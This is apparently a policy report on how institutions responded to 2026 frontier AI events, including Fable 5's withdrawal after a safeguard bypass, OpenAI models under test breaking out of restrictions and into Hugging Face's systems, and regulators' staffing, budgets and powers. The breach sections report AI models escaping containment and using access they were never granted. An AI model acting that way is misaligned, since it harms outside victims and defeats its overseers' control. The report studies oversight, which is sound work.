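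An executive order on advanced AI followed very quickly, on 2 June, 56 days after the Mythos announcement. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it worked with the government on the approach behind the order for about ten weeks up to the end of June, so the work had begun by late April.

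Thirty days would also be enough for a standard evaluation. It is less certain how much the order changed, because officials had already been testing some unreleased models and a company could still decline to take part.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards. Nobody had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

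At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

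The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

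The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal.

During those days, Anthropic and the government trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That counts as institutional learning, though of a narrow kind. Its value for safety is doubtful if weaker models could already do the same work, and the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but anyone with access to the older models could repeat the comparison.

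It is much harder to tell what the government learned. Anthropic said publicly on the evening of the withdrawal that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability. CAISI could probably have checked this within days. If that fact decided the matter, the models could have returned well before the end of June.

Transformer gives a less technical explanation, in which the withdrawal resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI played only a peripheral part. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the withdrawal, but its results apparently had little influence. Its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help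 restore access. In terms of the four lags, much of the assessment came after the decision.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the same weeks as work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI's tests may have supported the restoration without deciding it. But if CAISI also thought highly of the old safeguards, its findings gave little reason to withdraw the model.

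Amazon's technique for getting round Fable's safeguards does not explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 also returned first, for approved American organisations. Officials may have worried more about who was using the models than about Amazon's technique, but that would not explain why they lifted the controls for foreign users four days later. The government has not published an account that would settle this.

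Acting first is reasonably defensible because a government can restore a model within a day but cannot undo an attack on a hospital or power grid. OpenAI acted on similar reasoning with Astra in August, but it had set the threshold and safeguards beforehand. Nobody had published what kind of bypass would justify withdrawing a model from sale. The directive may also have interrupted outside testing, because a ban on all foreign nationals, read literally, includes UK AISI staff.

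### Licensing without a licensing law

Transformer reports that the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, again with little involvement from CAISI. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice. Companies submit models under a voluntary framework, knowing that the Commerce Department can take a product off the market by sending a letter.

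The threat seems to work. When Anthropic got its models back, it promised officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards and technical staff to help with testing. Fortune (2026) saw this as an attempt to resolve security concerns in advance and avoid another delay.

This arrangement took shape within 85 days of the Mythos announcement. The Commerce Department, like Italy's data protection authority in 2023, could move quickly because it used a power it already had, in this case export controls. A licensing statute would have taken far longer to pass, but it would normally set criteria and a deadline for each decision and give companies a way to appeal. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models but wants it to rest on a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear".

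The lack of published reasons also limits what others can learn. A rival developer cannot tell from the Fable case which weaknesses it must fix before a launch, and a European regulator cannot tell whether American officials found something serious. Any lesson stays with the few people who took part, some of whom will leave their jobs.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The current proposal scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could discover it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero on the first criterion. If officials had agreed to such a scale beforehand, they could have spent June debating the technique's score instead of what to measure.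 The companies drafting the scale would benefit from a high threshold for government action, so an agency such as CAISI would have to check both the scale and the scores.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The models first reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July (day 0). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July (day 5). OpenAI noticed nothing unusual until its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July (day 8), three days after the disclosure. Its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July (day 10), OpenAI publicly stated that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

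OpenAI had seen earlier signs. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw models under test breaking their restrictions. After an outage, the security team opened an incident on 5 July and removed the weaknesses it knew about. By 8 July the affected service had been rebuilt, the company had restarted the tests, and the models had found new ways round the restrictions. The leaders responsible for the July response did not know how significant the earlier observations were.

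The detection lag depends on who has to know, because an employee may see a problem long before anyone who can stop the work hears of it. The alert came eight days after the break-in, but more than seven weeks after the first observation by an OpenAI team.

Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not add monitoring after the first incident. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, had it been running on these tests. Williams was judging with hindsight, and teams in large organisations often fail to pass on warnings. But the people who handled the July incident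 already knew that the models had exploited this service, so they had reason to watch it more closely even without any news from May.

### Waiting for OpenAI's account

Outsiders could not assess much until OpenAI told them more. By 24 July AI executives were demanding details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) without waiting for that report, on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed the paper, which included a checklist of actions for the coming week, month and quarter. By 29 July Hugging Face had published its own 23-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

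OpenAI's full report came out on 26 August, 36 days after its first disclosure and four weeks after Hugging Face's. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their independent investigation the same day. The Cloud Security Alliance showed that a profession can agree on practical advice within a week. However, it lacked the internal records needed to establish a central lesson, that OpenAI had missed its own warnings. The number of reviewers is also not a measure of how many companies followed the checklist.

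OpenAI made several changes before its report appeared. By 28 July it had deactivated the unreleased model mainly responsible. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also required monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools.

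OpenAI's new escalation rules cover who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes in practice are clearly linked to the evidence and came at most 38 days after OpenAI detected the breach. They are the best example of fast institutional learning in either case.

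This evidence is limited because most of it comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood examined how the models behaved during the incident, but that does not show that the new controls work. In August, OpenAI was still building more isolated test environments, and fully automatic shutdown was only a goal.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. OpenAI's statement may have prompted Anthropic to check its records or to publish what it found, but the timing alone does not prove this. If it prompted the check, it shortened Anthropic's detection lag.

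### The response in Brussels

A European association of small technology companies complained that Europe had met the breach with "silence" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A day later, on 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By that account, the Commission's detection lag was short, at most ten days for the OpenAI breach.

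But the Commission still depended on what the companies chose to tell it. In September, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, urged the AI Office to obtain access to models and run its own evaluations "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting" (quoted in Euronews, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026).

The AI Office gained the power to do so on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Lawmakers had fixed that date two years earlier, so the timing was not a response to the breach. If the models had broken out a year earlier, the Commission could have done little except ask questions.

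The Commission's first formal step was to send requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August, so the Commission sent them within 24 days of its powers beginning. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend, and the Commission confirmed them on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The breach did not involve copyright, so the Commission would probably have sent some of these questions even if the breach had not happened.

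In October the inquiry became more specific. The AI Office had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as summarised in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel of outside experts met specifically to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission's page about the panel. Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission's first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Three months after the breach, the Commission was still in the assessment stage.

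The Commission may also have to establish that the AI Act applies. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its scope. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Act's safety duties for the most advanced models begin when a company places them on the market, and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach, which may make it easier to apply the Act here than in a case involving only an internal model. If a later incident falls outside the Act, the Commission will learn of it only if a company reports it voluntarily or someone else discovers it.

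### The response in Washington

Members of Congress proposed legislation on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models. A separate bipartisan bill from six House members would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. Transformer describes an earlier draft bill with licensed outside auditors, so the breach probably gave existing ideas a better chance. However, introducing a bill does not itself change anyone's practice, and most bills in Congress never become law.

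NIST and two security agencies published their voluntary practices for containing AI agents on 16 October, 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI published its full report on day 36. If the agencies needed that report to understand what had gone wrong, they waited on OpenAI for more than 40% of that time. An obligation to give investigators early access to the records might have removed this delay, but faster drafting at NIST would not have.

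### Acting fast and learning fast

An institution can make its first decision quickly and still be slow to learn, that is, to change how it works because of what the evidence showed. The Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 within three days of the launch, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it would treat a similar bypass differently now. OpenAI also handled its early July incident in about three days, but it repaired the service before it understood what the models were doing and had to respond again two weeks later.

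Quick action can still help an institution learn if it keeps the damage small while people investigate. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, for example, staff pause the activity first, and the rules specify who may approve a restart. A government could suspend a model for a fixed period, publish the reason and say what evidence would end the suspension. Such an order would take somewhat longer to write than the letter of 12 June, but it would give the testers a question to answer.

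| Institution | Counted from | First dated response | Days | Change of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos announcement, 7 April | Test results, the following week | About 7 | None needed; testing is its normal work |
| White House | Mythos announcement, 7 April | Executive order, 2 June | 56 | Unclear; the framework is voluntary |
| European Commission | Mythos announcement, 7 April | Promise of access, June | 55–84 | None shown |
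| Commerce Department | Fable 5 launch, 9 June | Withdrawal, 12 June | 3 | Models need approval in practice; reasons unpublished |
| Anthropic | Withdrawal, 12 June | New safeguard, by 30 June | At most 18 | Yes, for one technique |
| Hugging Face | Breach, 11 July | Public disclosure, 16 July | 5 | Not dated |
| OpenAI | Breach, 11 July | Alert, 19 July | 8 | Yes, by 26 August (day 46) |
| Congress | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Bills, 23 July | 2 | None from the proposals |
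| Cloud Security Alliance | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Review, 27 July | 6 | Advice only |
| AI Office | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Requests to companies, by 26 August | At most 36 | First use of new powers; no decision on the breach |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Guidance, 16 October | 87 | Advice only |

The institutions could not all know of an event at the same time, so the starting dates differ and the rows do not form a ranking. For example, the Commission's 55 to 84 days mostly measure how long Anthropic took to agree.

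These two prominent events are also a poor guide to ordinary ones. Presidential advisers took an interest in Fable 5, and journalists and rival executives pressed OpenAI for details about the Hugging Face incident. When OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki, the incident drew no such attention at first and stayed secret for weeks. The monitoring in place missed it, and outside researchers eventually found it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Transformer, expects policy to change in short bursts after frightening events and very little in between. If he is right, dates collected just after a shock make institutions look faster than they usually are.

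Both events also involved hacking, and victims of hacking often have records that show when the intrusion began. Other harms, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or a hiring tool rejecting good applicants, have no obvious start date, so the delays are harder to measure. They may also be much longer than any in the table.

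## Staff, money and access to information: counts, audits and surveys

When Anthropic announced Mythos, the European Commission had few specialists and no legal right to see the model. The dates alone do not show which of these held it back more, but figures on staff, money and legal powers help to separate the two. These figures measure capacity and do not directly measure learning, because an agency can double its staff without changing how it works.

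### How many people

The EU's AI Office took about two years to reach the staff size announced for its first day. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About half a year before the first duties for general-purpose models applied, Axel Voss counted only around 85, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports more than 125 staff in autumn 2025. By mid-2026 the total had passed 140, as Henna Virkkunen told Parliament in a reply reported by Agence Europe.

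Only a minority of these people examine advanced models. Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Stan counted 36 in late July, and Uuk cites a New York Times estimate from September of about 40. Stan's lower figure may leave out support staff or reflect a few departures. On any of these counts, the unit is about half the size of UK AISI's technical staff a year earlier, in August 2025, when about 90 of the institute's roughly 250 employees were technical.

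CAISI is smaller than UK AISI too. In mid-2026 Transformer put UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. If UK AISI still had about 250 people, CAISI had fewer than about 83. Headcount doesn't measure skill, though, and CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI.

Comparisons between these bodies depend heavily on which staff are counted. Voss claimed that Britain had five times the EU's capacity, but he compared the whole British institute, then over 150 people, with only the 30 EU staff implementing the Act. The institute had less than twice as many people as the whole AI Office. Company figures are even harder to compare, because developers seldom publish them and safety work is spread across many teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the group working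 on the long-term risks of very advanced AI had shrunk from about 30 people to 16. That count excluded everyone who worked on misuse, security or ordinary product safety.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, while the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts it at $15 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The other $5 million is one year's share of a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for technology projects. The lower figure may be more current, because the loan covered only those two years.

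| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | More than 140 (mid-2026), about 40 of them in the safety unit | €46.5 million (2025 figure) |
| CAISSI | Probably below 83 (mid-2026) | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan (fiscal 2026) |
| UK AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | About £66 million a year |

The British figure, from the institute's own website, equals nearly $90 million. That fits Transformer's statement that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, and roughly fits the eight-to-one ratio in the ABC News story, which leaves out the loan. The £100 million also quoted for Britain was the institute's starting fund, so comparing it with the AI Office's €46.5 million is misleading.

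The US Food and Drug Administration spends around $2.1 billion a year on overseeing drugs, about 140 times CAISI's $15 million. Part of the difference arises because the FDA decides on every new drug and inspects factories around the world, whereas CAISI approves nothing. The comparison shows what a country will pay for a licensing system, but it is little help in estimating what a testing centre needs.

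IFP made a more direct estimate by pricing the staff, computing power and contracts needed for each task that the White House's AI Action Plan gave the centre. A basic version would cost $26 million a year and a full one $84 million. The White House's request for fiscal 2027, written before Mythos, was $27 million. According to Transformer, a House bill would authorise $20 million because a procedural rule blocked anything higher, while a separate draft proposes $100 million. Congress must still appropriate any money it authorises.

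One assumption behind the $84 million figure, about how long tests last, looks too hopeful. IFP expects most tests, once built, to run "for many years before needing major updates", freeing their builders for other work. UK AISI's hacking tests have lasted only months. If tests in other fields become outdated as quickly, the centre would have to keep its test builders permanently, and the full version would cost more.

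### Why posts stay empty

The AI Office's recent job advertisements offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. These are good by academic standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Hiring takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, which further shrinks the pool of candidates. At least two of its employees moved to UK AISI in 2025.

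The senior posts were among the slowest to fill. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, CFG complained that the office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after its creation. Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn. The office has since appointed an adviser, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

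Britain avoided several of these problems by design. UK AISI can pay more than ordinary civil service rates, accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and bypassed much of the government's usual procedures. Within three months of its founding, it had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. Having no law to enforce probably made it easier to staff quickly, since it needed researchers but not lawyers or inspectors.

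The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington stopped at $195,200 in 2025. NIST has some ways to pay senior scientists more, but its budget limits how often it can use them. The centre's whole appropriation would pay for ten people at a million dollars each. Anyone who works on classified tests also has to wait for a security clearance. Most top-secret applications took around eight months in late 2024, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles them. If AI capability doubles every four months, it doubles twice in that time.

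### Who directs CAISSI

The American centre has also lacked a stable leader. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

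In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the reason for the move was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News gave a slightly different account in November, citing two former officials who said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources.

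The change could shorten the decision lag, because testers may find it easier to be heard if they work closer to the presidential advisers who decided what happened to Fable 5. Supporters also hope it will bring more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry or the president. If that happens, the White House may learn of a danger sooner, but hospitals, state regulators and foreign governments may learn of it later or never.

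The June executive order had already moved some testing out of public view. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. The NSA has far more experience of hacking than CAISI, so the results may be better, but fewer people can act on them.

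### What overseers can demand

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three testing bodies. UK AISI and CAISI rely on agreements that companies can end, whereas the AI Office can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and can fine those that give false or incomplete answers. It can also evaluate a model, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.

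The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. He writes that the "simple request for information" was more complicated than its title suggests. In the autumn the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

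In early December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

A legal right to information is also of little use if nobody can check the answers. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

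Incident reports are the main information that companies must send without being asked.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
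| AI Act, high-risk systems (stand-alone ones from December 2027) | 15 days, 10 for deaths and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

These deadlines start only once a company knows of an incident, so they would have changed little in the Hugging Face case. A five-day limit counted from OpenAI's alert on 19 July would have expired on 24 July, and the Commission says OpenAI had already informed it by 21 July.

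The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report deception by a model, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone might fall outside both categories.

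Deadlines can also be too short. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, advises against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. It also recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, so that a company does not accidentally trigger a reporting duty by telling its peers about a weakness. The slides describe the practice of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members would benefit from lighter duties. The Code of Practice offers a reasonable compromise by asking for a short first report and allowing a fuller one later.

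Employees and customers can reach overseers without going through the company. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower tool went online in November 2025, but EU law did not protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act until August 2026. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. After OpenAI's dismissals, staff may care more about how courts apply such protections than about the number of channels.

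### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these duties concern models that companies sell. Lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act's research exemption covers the summer's incidents, but Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The American voluntary framework focuses on planned releases.

California requires somewhat more. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. At current doubling times, the length of tasks that models can complete grows 1.7-fold in three months. The summaries cover only the assessments that a company chose to make. No rule in the table requires a developer to announce that it has finished a stronger model and started using it for its own research,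 although Anthropic and OpenAI first use their most capable systems this way.

### What the audits measured

Most audits of government capacity have examined how agencies use AI, and only a few have examined how they oversee it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 of them in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but 15 of the 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate entries. An agency that cannot keep an accurate list of its own AI systems will probably struggle to track other people's, though the audit did not test that.

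Britain's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), and 87 replied. Of these, 70% said a lack of skills hindered them from adopting AI. Regulators presumably face the same shortage, but a body that lacks people to build a chatbot may still have people who can investigate one, so neither figure measures oversight capacity.

A later GAO report, *Use and Oversight in Financial Services* (2025), found that the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises American credit unions, cannot examine the technology companies that sell them AI products, although banking regulators have this power. GAO suggested in 2015 that Congress consider closing this gap, but Congress had not done so by 2025.

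Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the best regular audit of what AI companies tell the public. Its researchers score developers out of 100 for disclosure, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the criteria and the set of companies between editions, so the fall does not prove that individual companies became more secretive. The second *International AI Safety Report* also treats the gap between what developers and governments know as an obstacle to policy, but it is a review of research and did not survey regulators.

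### Staff without access, access without staff

A simple model shows how the two constraints interact. If an office has S evaluators, each assessment takes k person-months of work, and companies make A models available each month, the number of assessments it can complete in a month is

N = min(S/k, A)

If 20 people in the AI Office's safety unit run tests and a full assessment takes 10 person-months, the unit can assess two models a month. Before August 2026 the unit had no access to Mythos, so even a staff of 200 could not have assessed it. Since then the Commission has been able to demand access, but developers release nearly eight models a month, so staff is now the tighter limit if the office wants to test them all. Two assessments a month are more than enough if it tests only the record-setting models, which arrive about 53 days apart.

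An agency can have many staff and still lack access. CISA, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, has far more employees than CAISI, but according to IFP it still lacked access to Mythos weeks after the announcement. The credit union supervisor has hundreds of examiners but no right to send them to an AI supplier. People without access can still test open-weight models, build new tests and read what others publish, but they work with evidence that somebody else selected.

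Oversight institutions get less out of access to models when they have few staff. Both CAISI and UK AISI tested unreleased American models in 2026. Transformer notes that the documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI's larger team probably explains part of this difference, although CAISI may have shared findings that are secret or that the companies did not credit to it.

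Staff and access together do not guarantee influence, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the American centre. More money would let it test more models but would not create that duty, so some lawmakers want to write its role into law or move it to another department.

A government can also grant access faster than it can add staff. The AI Office gained its powers overnight, but its workforce took about 18 months to grow from 85 to just over 140, or roughly three people a month. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports plans to hire another 53. If those posts come on top of the 140 and hiring continues at the same pace, filling them will take about 17 months, or four doublings. An office that waits for new powers before it recruits will therefore spend much of its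 first two years with more access than it can use.

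## Comparisons with other technologies: how fast overseers have learned before

Regulators of reactors, aircraft, medicines and hazardous waste have also had too few staff or depended on what companies told them. Their cases are old enough to follow to the end, which is not yet possible for most AI rules. The table divides the time taken by five of their responses into the four lags. Where an institution assessed and decided in one process, the assessment column gives the time for both.

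| Institution and starting event | Detection | Assessment | Decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear industry: Three Mile Island accident, 28 March 1979 | Same day | At most 9 months, with the decision | Inspection body founded by December 1979 | Inspections from 1980 |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: same accident | Same day | 14 months, with the decision | Action Plan, May 1980 | Up to 9 years |
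| US Federal Aviation Administration: Lion Air crash, 29 October 2018 | At most 9 days | 123 days | 3 days | Immediate |
| European Medicines Agency: first vaccine data, 6 October 2020 | None | 76 days | Same day | 6 days |
| US Environmental Protection Agency: law of 8 November 1984 | Before the law | 24 to 66 months, with the decision | Five rules, 1986 to 1990 | Up to 2 years |

### Three Mile Island

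On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. The regulator knew of the accident within hours, but it had missed a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues in writing, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The detection lag was 18 months, counted from the Davis-Besse incident.

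Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects its members' plants and tells them about one another's near-accidents. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* dates its incorporation to before the final report of the President's commission on the accident, while other accounts put the founding after that report, in December 1979.

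The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up an Action Plan with 176 items and expected to finish most of them by January 1983. In 1985, GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission should report on progress in implementing lessons learned* found that power companies would not complete some of the work until 1989, a decade after the accident. The comparison with INPO is somewhat unfair, because a new association can start inspecting as soon as it has inspectors, whereas many of the NRC's items required new equipment in dozens of reactors. But the NRC was also slow on training, which needed little equipment. GAO's *Problems and Delays Overshadow NRC's Initial Success in Improving Reactor Operators' Capabilities* (1982) urged the NRC to make a formal agreement with INPO so that it could at least follow the industry's progress.

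Membership in INPO is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The companies accept this scrutiny because they believe an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

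A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho also describes, modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These are measures of reliability, and INPO's contribution to safety is harder to judge because the NRC's rules changed in the same years. The arrangement may also depend on its original members. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

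### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, five years after Boeing applied. The plane's new software, MCAS, relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people.

Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews which existing procedures to use, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing memo (2019). The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software, although the FAA estimated in December that an uncorrected fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The House Transportation Committee discusses this analysis under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety". On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing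 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so.

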